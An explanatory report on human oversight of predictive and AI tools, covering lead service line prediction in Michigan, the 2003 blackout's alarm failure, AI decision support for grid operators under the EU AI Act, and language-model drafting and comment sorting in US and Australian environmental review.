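In 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its lead rules to require water systems to inventory their service lines. The EPA's guidance on inventories mentions predictive modelling and BlueConduit's work, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out*. Michigan has its own inventory requirement, and the state regulator encourages utilities to use predictions to meet it.

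*Detroit's lead service line replacement program to use cost-efficient location technology* (City of Detroit, 2021) describes a plan to dig at 384 homes instead of more than 300,000 and have BlueConduit predict the pipe material at the rest. The city estimated that this would save $165 million. If the 384 homes are a random sample, they are enough to estimate the citywide share of lead lines to within about five percentage points. They provide far less information about any particular house, so the prediction for that house depends heavily on its age, location and permit records.

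Part of the $165 million cost is also only postponed. Michigan does not allow utilities to connect lead service lines to new mains, so Detroit's crews must still inspect every line when they replace a street's main. The city can use the prediction to plan and budget, but it relies on the crew's inspection to determine whether a line must be replaced.

BlueConduit has inventoried 6.6 million lines in more than 350 communities in the United States and Canada, according to the University of Michigan. The company reports a hit rate above 90% for customers that have begun replacing pipes. It also says its models routinely identify 80% to 90% or more of lead lines; at 80%, they would miss one in five.

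### When the model wrongly predicts copper

The utility pays for an unnecessary dig when the model predicts lead and a crew finds copper. If the model wrongly predicts copper, the utility saves that money, but the household keeps drinking water from a lead pipe. The mistake may go undiscovered for years because crews have no reason to dig there.

Suppose a city has 30,000 homes, 35% of them with hazardous lines, and uses a model with the error rates from the 2017 test in Flint. The model would class about 14,500 homes as safe, and 315 of them, or one in 46, would have hazardous lines. If it caught 80% of the hazardous lines instead of 97%, it would miss 2,100. Checking every home the first model classed as safe would cost about $11,500 for each hazardous line found with hydrovacs, or more than $110,000 with conventional digs. A utility that considers only its own budget would probably not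 check these homes, even though lead is especially dangerous for young children.

Residents cannot always find the mistake themselves. In the Flint data, about 59% of homes where the private part of the line was copper had lead in the public part. Those homes were not a random sample, but a family that sees copper in its basement should not assume that the rest of the line is safe. An inventory should distinguish inspected lines from lines that a model predicts are copper. If a household knows that its line is only predicted to be copper, it can use a filter and ask for a water test while it waits for a crew to inspect the line.

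## Power-grid control rooms: alarms, recommendations and the duty of human oversight

Operators in a power-grid control room manage lines and substations they cannot see, so they rely on software to show them the state of the grid. Some now also use software that recommends what to do when a line carries too much power. Unlike Flint's crews, who could check a prediction by digging a hole, grid operators usually have to check one computer's output against another's, sometimes within minutes.

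The blackout of 14 August 2003 showed the danger of relying on control-room software. It cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy had failed without the company noticing. MISO, the regional coordinator responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's grid, also had software problems that afternoon.

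### An afternoon without alarms

Alarm software scans thousands of measurements and alerts operators when a switch changes position or a reading passes a limit. At 14:14 FirstEnergy's software stalled while processing one alarm, and no more alerts came. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid measurements, so operators could have found the trouble by checking their screens one at a time, but they did not know they needed to.

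| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's model of the grid gives a bad result |
| 13:31 | A generating unit that helps supply Cleveland shuts down | FirstEnergy does not check whether its grid could survive another loss |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones five minutes later, and a FirstEnergy operator dismisses the report |
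| 14:41–14:54 | | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails, then its backup |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good | An operator tells IT staff about the missing alarms a minute later |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails and the cascade begins | MISO's tools have been fully working for two minutes |

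The backup server failed because it had taken over the alarm program while it was still stalled. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to refresh, and the pens on some paper charts drew flat lines.

Operators made an omission error when they took the silence to mean that conditions were normal. But they also received calls from AEP, MISO, a nuclear plant and their own field staff, and they relied on outdated information on their screens to discount what the callers said. Because they had access to evidence that contradicted the screens, this counts as automation bias even under the narrow definition proposed by Jovchevski and colleagues.

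NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the industry's reliability body, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. That is reasonable, but the operators on shift had made few of those decisions. The utility, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow into the paths of all three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41. It also knew that the alarm program had failed before and had decided to replace the whole control system, but had not yet done so.

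FirstEnergy had also not set up a warning for a failure of the alarm program itself. Checking only that the program was running might not have been enough, because IT staff did that after the 15:08 restart and wrongly concluded that they had fixed the problem. A better safeguard would send a test alarm through the whole system every minute and use separate equipment to alert operators if the test did not reach their screens.

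Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Suppose disconnection would have cost $20 million. The blackout cost at least $4 billion, so the cost-loss rule favours disconnection once the chance of a blackout passes 0.5%. Operators who thought the grid was healthy had no reason to make that calculation.

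### What a state estimator does

MISO's faulty tool was a state estimator, a program that works out the voltages and power flows across a grid from incomplete and slightly inconsistent measurements. It combines the measurements with a model of which lines connect to which substations and whether each line is in service. Typically, it looks for the voltages x that minimise

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²,

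where zᵢ is a meter reading, hᵢ(x) is the reading the model would produce at those voltages, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The division gives reliable meters more weight.

Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two take it out. The meters read 100 megawatts (MW) in and 60 and 46 MW out. They cannot all be right, because a substation does not store power. If the meters are equally reliable, the estimator adjusts each by 2 MW, to 102, 58 and 44.

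Small corrections don't work if the estimator's model shows a line in service that is really out, because no set of voltages then fits the readings. MISO had this problem twice on 14 August. An analyst fixed the first case by 13:07, but he had switched off the automatic runs, which took place every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching them back on. When colleagues restarted the runs at about 14:40, the estimator failed again because a line in southern Ohio had since hit a tree and gone out of service. A MISO operator mistakenly said that this line was in service, and an engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work with it.

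The loss of that line had no significant effect on FirstEnergy's grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that it mattered only because it stopped the estimator from working, which left MISO unable to run its contingency analysis promptly. Contingency analysis starts from the estimated state and simulates the loss of each line or power plant in turn. A grid that can survive any single loss is "N-1 secure". FirstEnergy's grid was no longer N-1 secure after 15:05, and the company did not routinely run contingency analysis itself.

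### What an operator can do about an overload

Suppose three identical lines carry 900 MW into a city and each can carry 400. Each is carrying 300, so none is overloaded. But if one fails, the other two must carry 450 each. To make the grid N-1 secure, the operator has to cut the total to 800 MW.

The cheapest remedy is often switching, which means changing the connections inside a substation so that some power takes another route. This costs almost nothing but can weaken the grid elsewhere. Another remedy is redispatch, in which one power plant is paid to produce less and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, is paid to produce more. At a net cost of €80 per megawatt-hour, redispatching 100 MW for four hours costs €32,000. The operator may also be able to use batteries or limit some customers' consumption. The last resort is cutting customers off, known as load shedding.

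Operators can start some remedies after a line has failed, but they must start slower ones beforehand. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) define the "last time to decide" as the latest moment an operator can start an action, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a power plant needs 15 to change its output, the operator has five minutes to choose redispatch, but 15 to choose switching if that takes only five. In most control rooms, engineers still look for remedies by hand and test them in a simulator.

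### How software ranks the options

GridOptions, a tool used by the Dutch grid operator TenneT, searches for switching plans up to a day ahead. It is one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in a control room. Its search method, called quality-diversity optimisation, keeps good plans of several types, so operators do not get a list of near-identical options. It compares the plans on grid security and complexity.

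Suppose plan A needs one switching action and leaves the busiest line at 98% of its limit, while plan B needs four and leaves it at 85%. Ranking the plans by a single score requires setting how many percentage points of loading one switching action is worth. If each action adds four points, plan B has the lower, better score (101 against 102), but at five points plan A does (103 against 105). GridOptions instead shows the advantages and disadvantages of each plan and leaves this judgement to the operator.

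A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error in a simulated grid. It estimates the value of taking action a in state s, roughly as

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward for keeping the grid within its limits, s′ is the state that follows, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent can therefore rank an action first because it leaves the grid easier to manage in three hours' time, even if another action relieves the line more now.

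Much of the early work came from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE has organised since 2019. Entrants built agents that kept simulated grids running. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, cites several winning entries, including one by Yoon and colleagues that evaluated each switching action by the grid layout it would produce. The competitions helped researchers compare agents, but good scores on a simulated grid are not evidence that operators make better decisions with an agent's advice.

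### What a simulation check can miss

The software or the operator can simulate a recommendation before anyone acts on it. This catches many mistakes because the simulator applies the laws of physics rather than the agent's learned patterns. But if the simulator and the agent start from the same faulty estimate of the grid's state, a plan can pass the check and still may not work on the real grid. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) warns that missing or wrong data are common in real grids, and that tiny changes in the input can mislead models trained on data.

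A check also covers only the failures that someone chose to simulate. A grid with 1,000 lines and plants has 1,000 possible single losses, about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. FirstEnergy lost three lines in 36 minutes. It could have repeated the N-1 analysis after each loss instead of simulating every set of three beforehand, but only if someone knew that a line was out of service.

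The limits in the model can also be wrong. FirstEnergy's three lines hit trees and failed at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so a simulation that tested only for overloads would have shown all three as safe. Day-ahead plans also rely on forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand.

### Trials with grid operators

The most informative published trial is TenneT's. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it, one at a time. They first took each operator through a series of small tasks and noted where the operator needed help. Three operators later worked freely on a few larger tasks and rated the workload.

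| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants | 8 senior operators |
| Guided tasks | 11 each; nobody failed, and four operators needed no help |
| Workload (0–100) | 0, from 3 operators |
| Usability (0–100) | 91.7, from 3 operators |
| Trust (0–100) | 69.2, from 8 operators |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Not tested |
| Response time | Not reported |

These results show that operators can use the tool, but not that they make better or faster decisions with it. Two of the three who rated the workload were chosen because they had done very well on the guided tasks, and a rating of zero probably reflects easy tasks and a quiet session. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written at TenneT, describes much harder everyday conditions. Operators search for information across many separate systems, and conditions often depart from the forecast, which leaves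 them less time to find a good remedy.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test included no cases in which the tool gave poor advice. This is the most important gap, because it leaves the rate of commission errors unknown. TenneT staff took part in the research, so an independent trial would also be useful.

TenneT and RTE are partners in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but no results from operators. Bessa (2026), the project's coordinator, presented its grid assistant in *AINETUS* in February. The assistant includes a component meant to predict when the AI agent will fail, and he planned to bring the parts together on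 a system at RTE in April. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the assistant is now open source, so other companies can test it. The release does not cover how often operators accept the assistant's mistakes.

### Recommend, critique, or act unless vetoed

Designers can divide the work between operator and software in at least three ways. The software can recommend a plan for the operator to accept or reject. It can wait for the operator's plan and then point out problems with it. Or it can announce a plan and carry it out unless the operator stops it. No published trial with grid operators seems to compare the three, so the case for each rests on reasoning and on experiments in other fields.

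A recommendation is quick to use, but it may stop the operator from looking for a better option. The developers of GridOptions try to avoid this by giving evidence for and against several plans. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) claim in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The idea is plausible, but TenneT's trial did not test it. The tool also does not yet show how uncertain its results are, so an operator can see a plan's drawbacks but not how reliable the figures are.

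When software critiques operators' plans, the operators commit to a judgement before seeing the software's, which reduced agreement with wrong advice in some of the experiments described earlier. They also stay in practice at making these judgements. But this approach takes longer, and an operator may never think of the best of thousands of possible switching plans. Operators could also take a lack of criticism for approval when the software has stopped working, much as FirstEnergy's operators took a lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. GridOptions cannot yet work this way because operators cannot enter their own plans for comparison.

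Letting the software act unless an operator vetoes it is the fastest option, and it may be the only one when a decision is due before a person could finish checking. But the action then goes ahead even if the operator never looked at it. If a check takes five minutes and the software acts after two, the operator can't finish the check in time to use the veto. Even with enough time, an operator who vetoes too many good actions can lower overall accuracy, though that may be acceptable because a wrong switching action can do far more harm than a needless veto.

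The choice should therefore depend on the time available. When operators plan for the next day, they have time to draft a plan and use software to look for weaknesses in it. During the day, a short list of compared options makes more sense. Automatic action is easiest to defend for a few narrow, well-tested tasks that must be done faster than people can act. Relays that disconnect faulty lines already work this way. Leyli-abadi and colleagues favour increasing autonomy gradually, and would consider more for GridOptions only after the present version has proved reliable.

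### Time to check and loss of skill

Whichever design a company chooses, checking a recommendation properly takes time. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* describes a scenario in which a dispatcher monitors the grid at five-minute intervals and gets recommendations with a predicted effect and a confidence level. She can accept a recommendation, ask for an explanation, or use a simulator to look for another action. If recommendations arrived every five minutes and each took five minutes to check, she could do nothing else. A company that wants proper checks has to limit the number of recommendations or employ more people.

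Operators may also forget how to manage without the tool. The plans for full AI control in AI4REALNET's framework require people to take over the detailed work when the system develops a fault. The work is hardest then, and operators who work by hand only during faults will get little practice. The company could have them plan without the tool on some days and compare the results, which would also show how much the tool adds.

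New operators, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, note that overworked experts have little time to train them. They suggest that language-model agents could help trainees explore how a grid behaves without first mastering every simulation program. Trainees could get much more practice this way, but they might also learn to ask for an answer without learning how to test it.

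### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in running critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. An agent that switches lines to prevent an overload seems to fit this definition. A tool that suggests plans for tomorrow is harder to classify, because an operator reviews the plans and several other safeguards remain. FirstEnergy's alarm software would probably fall outside the Act, since software that only follows rules written by people does not usually count as AI.

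Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article does not mention the opposite mistake, under-reliance. Providers could therefore protect themselves by encouraging operators to doubt every recommendation, even though rejecting a good plan can also overload a line.

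Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here the grid company), to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the law makes only the provider explicitly responsible for awareness of automation bias, although the deployer controls workload, staffing and training. They argue that deployers should also have to address the bias, as far as they control its causes. The problem is smaller where one company is both provider and deployer, as TenneT may be with GridOptions.

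The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses. Grid companies could use the delay to run the missing trials.

### Can a law require attention?

One objection to the Act is that it can require a company to assign someone to oversee the system, but can't make that person think about its recommendations. The provider might meet the awareness duty with a warning in the manual, and the operator might sign a form and then accept every recommendation. If something went wrong, the company could point to the operator as proof of oversight, so the Act would create someone to blame without making the grid safer.

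Laux and Ruschemeier share part of this worry but reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing should not satisfy it. Regulators can also inspect the conditions that affect operators' attention without measuring attention itself. They can ask how many recommendations an operator receives per hour, how long a check takes and whether the company punishes overrides that turn out to be wrong.

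Proving that automation bias caused a particular mistake is much harder, because one decision is rarely enough to establish a bias. Experts could look at time stamps, since an operator who accepts a complicated plan after three seconds has probably not checked it. But a log would look much the same whether an operator skipped a step out of expertise or inattention. In TenneT's trial, operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows the exact switching actions because they already knew them.

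Testing operators with deliberately wrong recommendations would give better evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard, but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. Testing should be easier for a grid than for hiring, because a simulator can often show whether a plan would overload a line, while people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair. The test would need many cases. If TenneT's eight operators each saw one wrong plan and all rejected it, the true acceptance rate for wrong plans could still be as high as 31%. Giving each operator twenty wrong plans, hidden among good ones, would be far more informative, though operators are likely to be more alert in a training session than on a real night shift.

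## Language models in environmental review and project approval

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. The resulting documents can run to thousands of pages, and agencies have begun testing language models that search old reviews, sort public comments and draft text. Environmental reviewers often have weeks to check a model's work, while a grid operator may have minutes. But a single draft can contain dozens of factual claims, and someone has to check each one against a source.

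### What an environmental impact statement must do

Suppose a company wants to dig a copper mine in a national forest. If the mine could significantly harm the environment, the US Forest Service must prepare an environmental impact statement. The statement explains the project's purpose and compares the mine with alternatives, including not building it. It also describes the land, water, wildlife and communities nearby and predicts how the mine would affect them. A shorter environmental assessment may be enough for a project unlikely to do significant harm.

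*Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) explains that courts require agencies to take a "hard look" at environmental effects but do not tell them what to decide. NEPA does not stop the Forest Service from approving a mine that will dry up a spring, provided the agency has studied and disclosed the loss. Opponents therefore tend to attack the review document, arguing that it left out an effect, ignored an alternative or failed to answer a comment. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (Thomas, Howe and colleagues, 2026) calls NEPA one of the most litigated federal statutes of the past half-century.

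Agencies often write very long environmental impact statements to protect themselves in court. According to 2020 government figures that Saren cites, a statement took 4.5 years on average, and a quarter took more than six. Some of that time goes on field surveys and consultation, which faster writing would not shorten. Federal agencies produce more than 100,000 NEPA documents a year, including shorter reviews, with over a million pages, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *NEPATEC2.0*.

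### Searching old reviews

*PermitAI*, from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes the laboratory's tools of the same name for environmental review and project approval. SearchNEPA finds past reviews among more than 140,000 documents, and ChatNEPA answers questions about them. CommentNEPA sorts letters from the public. WriteNEPA drafts sections and checks their content against approved sources. More than 700 people have tested the search tools, and the laboratory reports "around 50% efficiency gains" in research but does not explain how it measured them.

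An early test showed that language models' accuracy in environmental review depends heavily on finding the right passage. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 1,590 questions about nine impact statements. The models scored between 73% and 81% when given the passage that contained the answer, but between 60% and 66% when given the whole document. Three of the five did worse with the whole document than with no document. Two of the models could not take in the longest documents, so the researchers had to cut the text. About half the questions needed only a yes or no, which makes scores of 60% less impressive than they look. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the scores are a poor guide to current tools.

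### Sorting public comments

When the Forest Service publishes a draft environmental impact statement on a proposed mine, residents, companies and campaign groups write in. Staff split each letter into separate points, put each point into a category such as water or wildlife, and prepare responses. Sorting takes about five minutes a comment, which can add up to thousands of hours for one project, according to PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025). The public's use of generative AI is increasing the number of letters.

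CommentNEPA summarises each letter, extracts the writer's concerns with supporting quotations, assigns each concern to one or more categories and then summarises each category. The software compares every quotation with the original letter, which guards against invented quotations but not missed concerns.

*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) compared a language-model tool's output with experts' earlier work on 1,616 letters from four environmental reviews. The tool quoted 23% of the sentences that experts had marked as substantive, and 74% of the sentences it quoted were ones experts had marked. It also found about half of the categories that experts had assigned to each letter.

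The low figure for sentences overstates the problem. Some experts mark whole paragraphs to preserve context, whereas the tool picks only a few quotations for each concern, so it can skip a marked sentence and still capture the concern. The tool also worked without the expert feedback it is designed to learn from. The missed categories are more worrying, though one project had 62 categories, some of them easy to confuse.

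PNNL nevertheless says the tool's results are generally similar to experts' and reports average time savings of 94%. If sorting a comment by hand takes five minutes, that leaves 18 seconds. That may be enough for a form letter, but not for a hydrologist's letter about the spring beside the mine. If the tool misses her point, officials may make an omission error because they have no prompt to reread the letter. An agency could estimate how often this happens by having staff read a random sample of letters in full.

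### 102 drafting tasks

PNNL and OpenAI also worked together on *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues), a test of drafting for which 19 experts turned sections of 22 published impact statements into 102 tasks. The published sections averaged 1,266 words and six references. For each task, an expert wrote instructions, listed the reference documents and drew up a marking scheme. One task was to describe land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The instructions called for five paragraphs and specified what the second should cover, down to the lights visible at night.

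The researchers tested three agents sold mainly to programmers: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent made a plan, converted the reference documents to text, searched them, wrote a draft and checked it for completeness. The researchers compared the agents with three simpler systems, called retrieval baselines, in which software picked out passages that seemed relevant and a model wrote the section from them, without repeated searching and revision.

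Each system wrote five drafts per task. Three language models then marked every draft five times against the expert's scheme and the published section. A score of 1 meant missing or seriously flawed, 3 meant partially correct, and 5 meant fully correct and complete. The table gives the combined scores.

| System | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (agent) | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
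| Codex CLI (agent) | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI (agent) | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5 (baseline) | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (baseline) | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.71 | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (baseline) | 1.68 | 4.10 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 2.21 |

The agents were much better than the baselines at accuracy and structure, but even the best one scored about one point lower for accuracy than for clarity. For the GPT-5 baseline, the gap was more than two points.

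The judges were the same three models that the baselines used, so each scored some of its own output. But all three gave Claude Code the highest overall score, so this overlap probably didn't decide the winner. The paper also reports a combined clarity score of 4.11 for the GPT-5 baseline, which should be no higher than 4.04 because the three judges' average scores were 4.04, 3.95 and 3.46. A simple average of these is 3.82, still far above the baseline's accuracy score.

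### Why clear writing is a poor guide to accuracy

This test suggests that a supervisor cannot rely on vague or muddled writing as a sign that a language model misunderstood the subject, as she often can with a colleague's draft. Gemini CLI had the lowest clarity score of the six systems but was more accurate than all three baselines. A supervisor who chose the clearest draft might therefore pick a less accurate one.

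Suppose a language model's draft puts a spring 3.2 miles from a mine and cites a survey, but the survey gives the distance as 0.32 miles. The sentence is formal and has a citation, so it looks as if someone has already checked it. If the supervisor accepts it without opening the survey, she makes a commission error. This is automation bias, because she could have found the correct figure in the survey. But the evidence that fluent writing makes people check less is still indirect.

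The same supervisor might find it even harder to notice that a draft had left out the spring altogether. A section that looks complete gives her little reason to ask what else should be in it. DraftNEPABench provides little evidence about this risk, because the experts' instructions already listed what each section should contain.

### What the experts thought of the drafts

Language models assigned all the scores in the table. Experts marked drafts for only 25 of the 102 tasks, and for each agent they saw only the one draft of five that the model judges had scored highest. An agency that asked for a single draft would usually get a worse one than the experts saw.

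| Agent | Overall, model judges (102 tasks) | Overall, experts (25 tasks) | Accuracy, experts | Clarity, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.75 | 4.10 | 4.12 | 4.09 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.90 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 3.62 |
| Codex CLI | 3.27 | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.18 |

The experts rated Claude Code's drafts no lower for accuracy than for clarity. They ranked Gemini CLI above Codex CLI, the reverse of the model judges' order, although Acharya and colleagues describe the rankings as consistent.

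The model judges may have been too strict about facts. Some of the published sections were out of date, and the agents could search the web, so a judge might mark down a newer and better figure. The researchers told the experts to accept such figures. The experts may also have missed mistakes in well-written drafts, which would be automation bias. They had set the tasks themselves, and other experts who marked some of the same drafts were stricter about accuracy. Researchers could test which explanation is right by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many the experts caught.

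The experts found drafts of simpler descriptive sections, such as those on existing air quality, more reliably usable than drafts of sections that had to combine data from many sources. They judged several of Claude Code's drafts at least as good as the published text, though they found them wordy and noticed some errors in the data. Some of Codex CLI's drafts took more work to fix than the section would have taken to write without AI.

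The tasks were easier than real work in one respect, because the agents received the right reference documents, while staff writing a new statement must find those documents and notice when they conflict. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that models may not point out incomplete or outdated sources unless someone asks them to. But Acharya and colleagues note that companies have released more capable models since the tests, so current agents may well be more accurate.

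### A saving of "up to roughly 15%"

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that coding agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. This appears to be the experts' estimate, not a measurement. Acharya and colleagues timed the agents, which took about 8 to 14 minutes per draft on average, but report no times for people writing sections with or without them. OpenAI does not explain how the experts reached the figure, or whether it allows for the time they would spend checking a draft.

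That omission could change the result. If five hours is 15% of the work, a subsection takes about 33 hours to write. A reviewer who had to make 60 extra checks, at five minutes each, would use up the five hours saved. Only the extra checks count, because writers also check their own facts. But someone who has just taken a distance from a survey can usually confirm it faster than someone who finds it in a finished draft.

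An "up to" figure also leaves out the drafts that add work. If three drafts save five hours each and a fourth takes ten extra hours to repair, the average saving is an hour and a quarter. The experts also spent time writing detailed instructions for every task, and an agency would have to do the same or accept less suitable drafts. A fair trial would randomly assign sections to be written with or without an agent, then time everything from the first instruction to final approval.

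OpenAI expects average approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall from months to weeks. Faster drafting alone could not achieve that. If drafting took up a quarter of a 4.5-year review, cutting drafting time by 15% would shorten the review by about two months. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is more cautious. Anurag Acharya, who led the research, said in PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) that the systems "still require human oversight".

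### Mistakes in approvals written by people

Officials make mistakes too, as a 2020 audit in Australia showed. Projects there need federal approval under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act if they may harm nationally important wildlife or places. The Australian National Audit Office examined the conditions that the environment department had attached to approvals, such as a duty to protect habitat before digging starts. In 79% of the approvals examined, some conditions did not follow the department's own guidance or contained clerical or administrative errors.

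This figure cannot show whether an agent or an official makes more mistakes, because it combines serious faults with small slips and covers approval conditions, not the descriptions of land and wildlife that the agents drafted. DraftNEPABench cannot show this either, because it used people's published work as the standard and did not score it. But the audit shows that a department can have people check every approval and still let many errors through. ANAO found that the department had no quality assurance framework for its assessments.

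Software might be more useful for checking officials' drafts than for writing them. A tool could flag a condition that requires a company to submit a plan but sets no deadline. An official could check the flag in seconds, so a false alarm would waste little time. Officials would still have to read the conditions the tool didn't flag.

### The Australian dispute of 2026

The Minerals Council of Australia, which represents mining companies, has asked the government to spend A$13 million on building AI tools into environmental approvals. The aim is to speed up decisions on mines, according to *Robodebt for the environment* (2026), a statement by the Biodiversity Council. The Council is a group of university experts who oppose automating the assessments.

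The complaint about delay is well founded. In 2018–19 the department made only 20 of 368 key decisions on time, and approval decisions were 116 days late on average. But ANAO also found inaccurate data, poor information systems, gaps in staff training and no system for deciding which work to do first. A drafting tool would not fix most of these problems, and bad data could make its drafts worse.

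The Biodiversity Council argues that the law is too vague for software to apply and gives the minister wide discretion. This is a strong objection to automated decisions, because if the law does not define an unacceptable loss of habitat, a model would have to use a threshold that Parliament never set. The objection is weaker when AI is used for drafting, since an official can ask for a summary of the evidence and then make the judgement. The Council recommends clearer rules, which it says would speed up assessments even without AI.

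Its second argument concerns missing data. A third of Australia's threatened species have never been monitored, according to research by members of the group, and data on most of the others are poor. A human assessor can phone a biologist who has unpublished records or ask Aboriginal elders about a sacred site. A model that finds no records of a cockatoo near a proposed mine might write that the bird is absent, even though nobody has looked for it. Poaching records can be missing for the same reason.

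Past decisions are also poor training data. The group argues that the law has failed to protect the environment, so a model trained on past approvals could repeat that failure. By June 2019 the government had approved 1,050 of the projects that went through full assessment and rejected 11, so a model that approved everything would match 99% of those decisions.

Hugh Possingham, an ecologist in the group, would spend the A$13 million on clearer rules and more assessors. If an assessor costs A$150,000 a year, the money would pay for about 29 of them for three years. The department had 141 approvals staff in early 2020, so this would have been an increase of about a fifth. A trial of the AI tools should therefore compare them with hiring more staff as well as with the current system.

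### Is Robodebt a fair comparison?

The Biodiversity Council warns that automated assessments could become another Robodebt, the automated debt recovery scheme that the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019. The scheme spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year and demanded money back from people who appeared overpaid. Averaging was not a lawful basis for the debts, and the government wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people before it ended the scheme.

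The comparison is closest where data are missing. Robodebt treated earnings as steady because it lacked records for each fortnight, and a model might similarly treat a species as absent because it lacks surveys. Either assumption would look like a fact in an official letter or report. A mistake about threatened animals could stay hidden for longer than a wrong debt, which the person who received the notice could dispute.

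But Robodebt was quite different from a language model that drafts a lawful assessment for an official to correct. It applied one simple rule to hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the environment department received only about 330 project referrals a year up to 2019, few enough that officials could realistically read the evidence on each. Robodebt's main fault was that the government chose an unlawful rule, and checking the arithmetic in each case would not have fixed that.

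The two sides may also disagree less than the warning suggests. The Biodiversity Council accepts that AI could write first drafts from standard material if a skilled officer reviews them thoroughly and makes the scientific assessment. It is unclear whether a department that misses 95% of its deadlines would give that officer enough time. If it did not, the AI's drafts could in effect become the decisions without anyone having planned it.

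### Who answers for an AI draft in US law

The US Department of the Interior, which manages large areas of federal land, has a similar safeguard. An order from its secretary, Doug Burgum, encourages staff to use AI for permits and environmental reviews but requires a "human-in-the-loop", according to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Like the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act, this requirement raises the question of how much the person must check. The firm notes that agencies have been cutting staff while trying to complete reviews faster, which leaves fewer people to do the checking.

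Invented citations can end up in official reports when checks fail. In May 2025 journalists found that a White House report on children's health, "Make America Healthy Again", cited studies that did not exist. The White House acknowledged problems with the report, and Beveridge & Diamond note that commenters blamed AI tools. A reviewer can catch a made-up study by looking it up, but it is harder to catch a real study that does not support the claim, because the reviewer has to read it.

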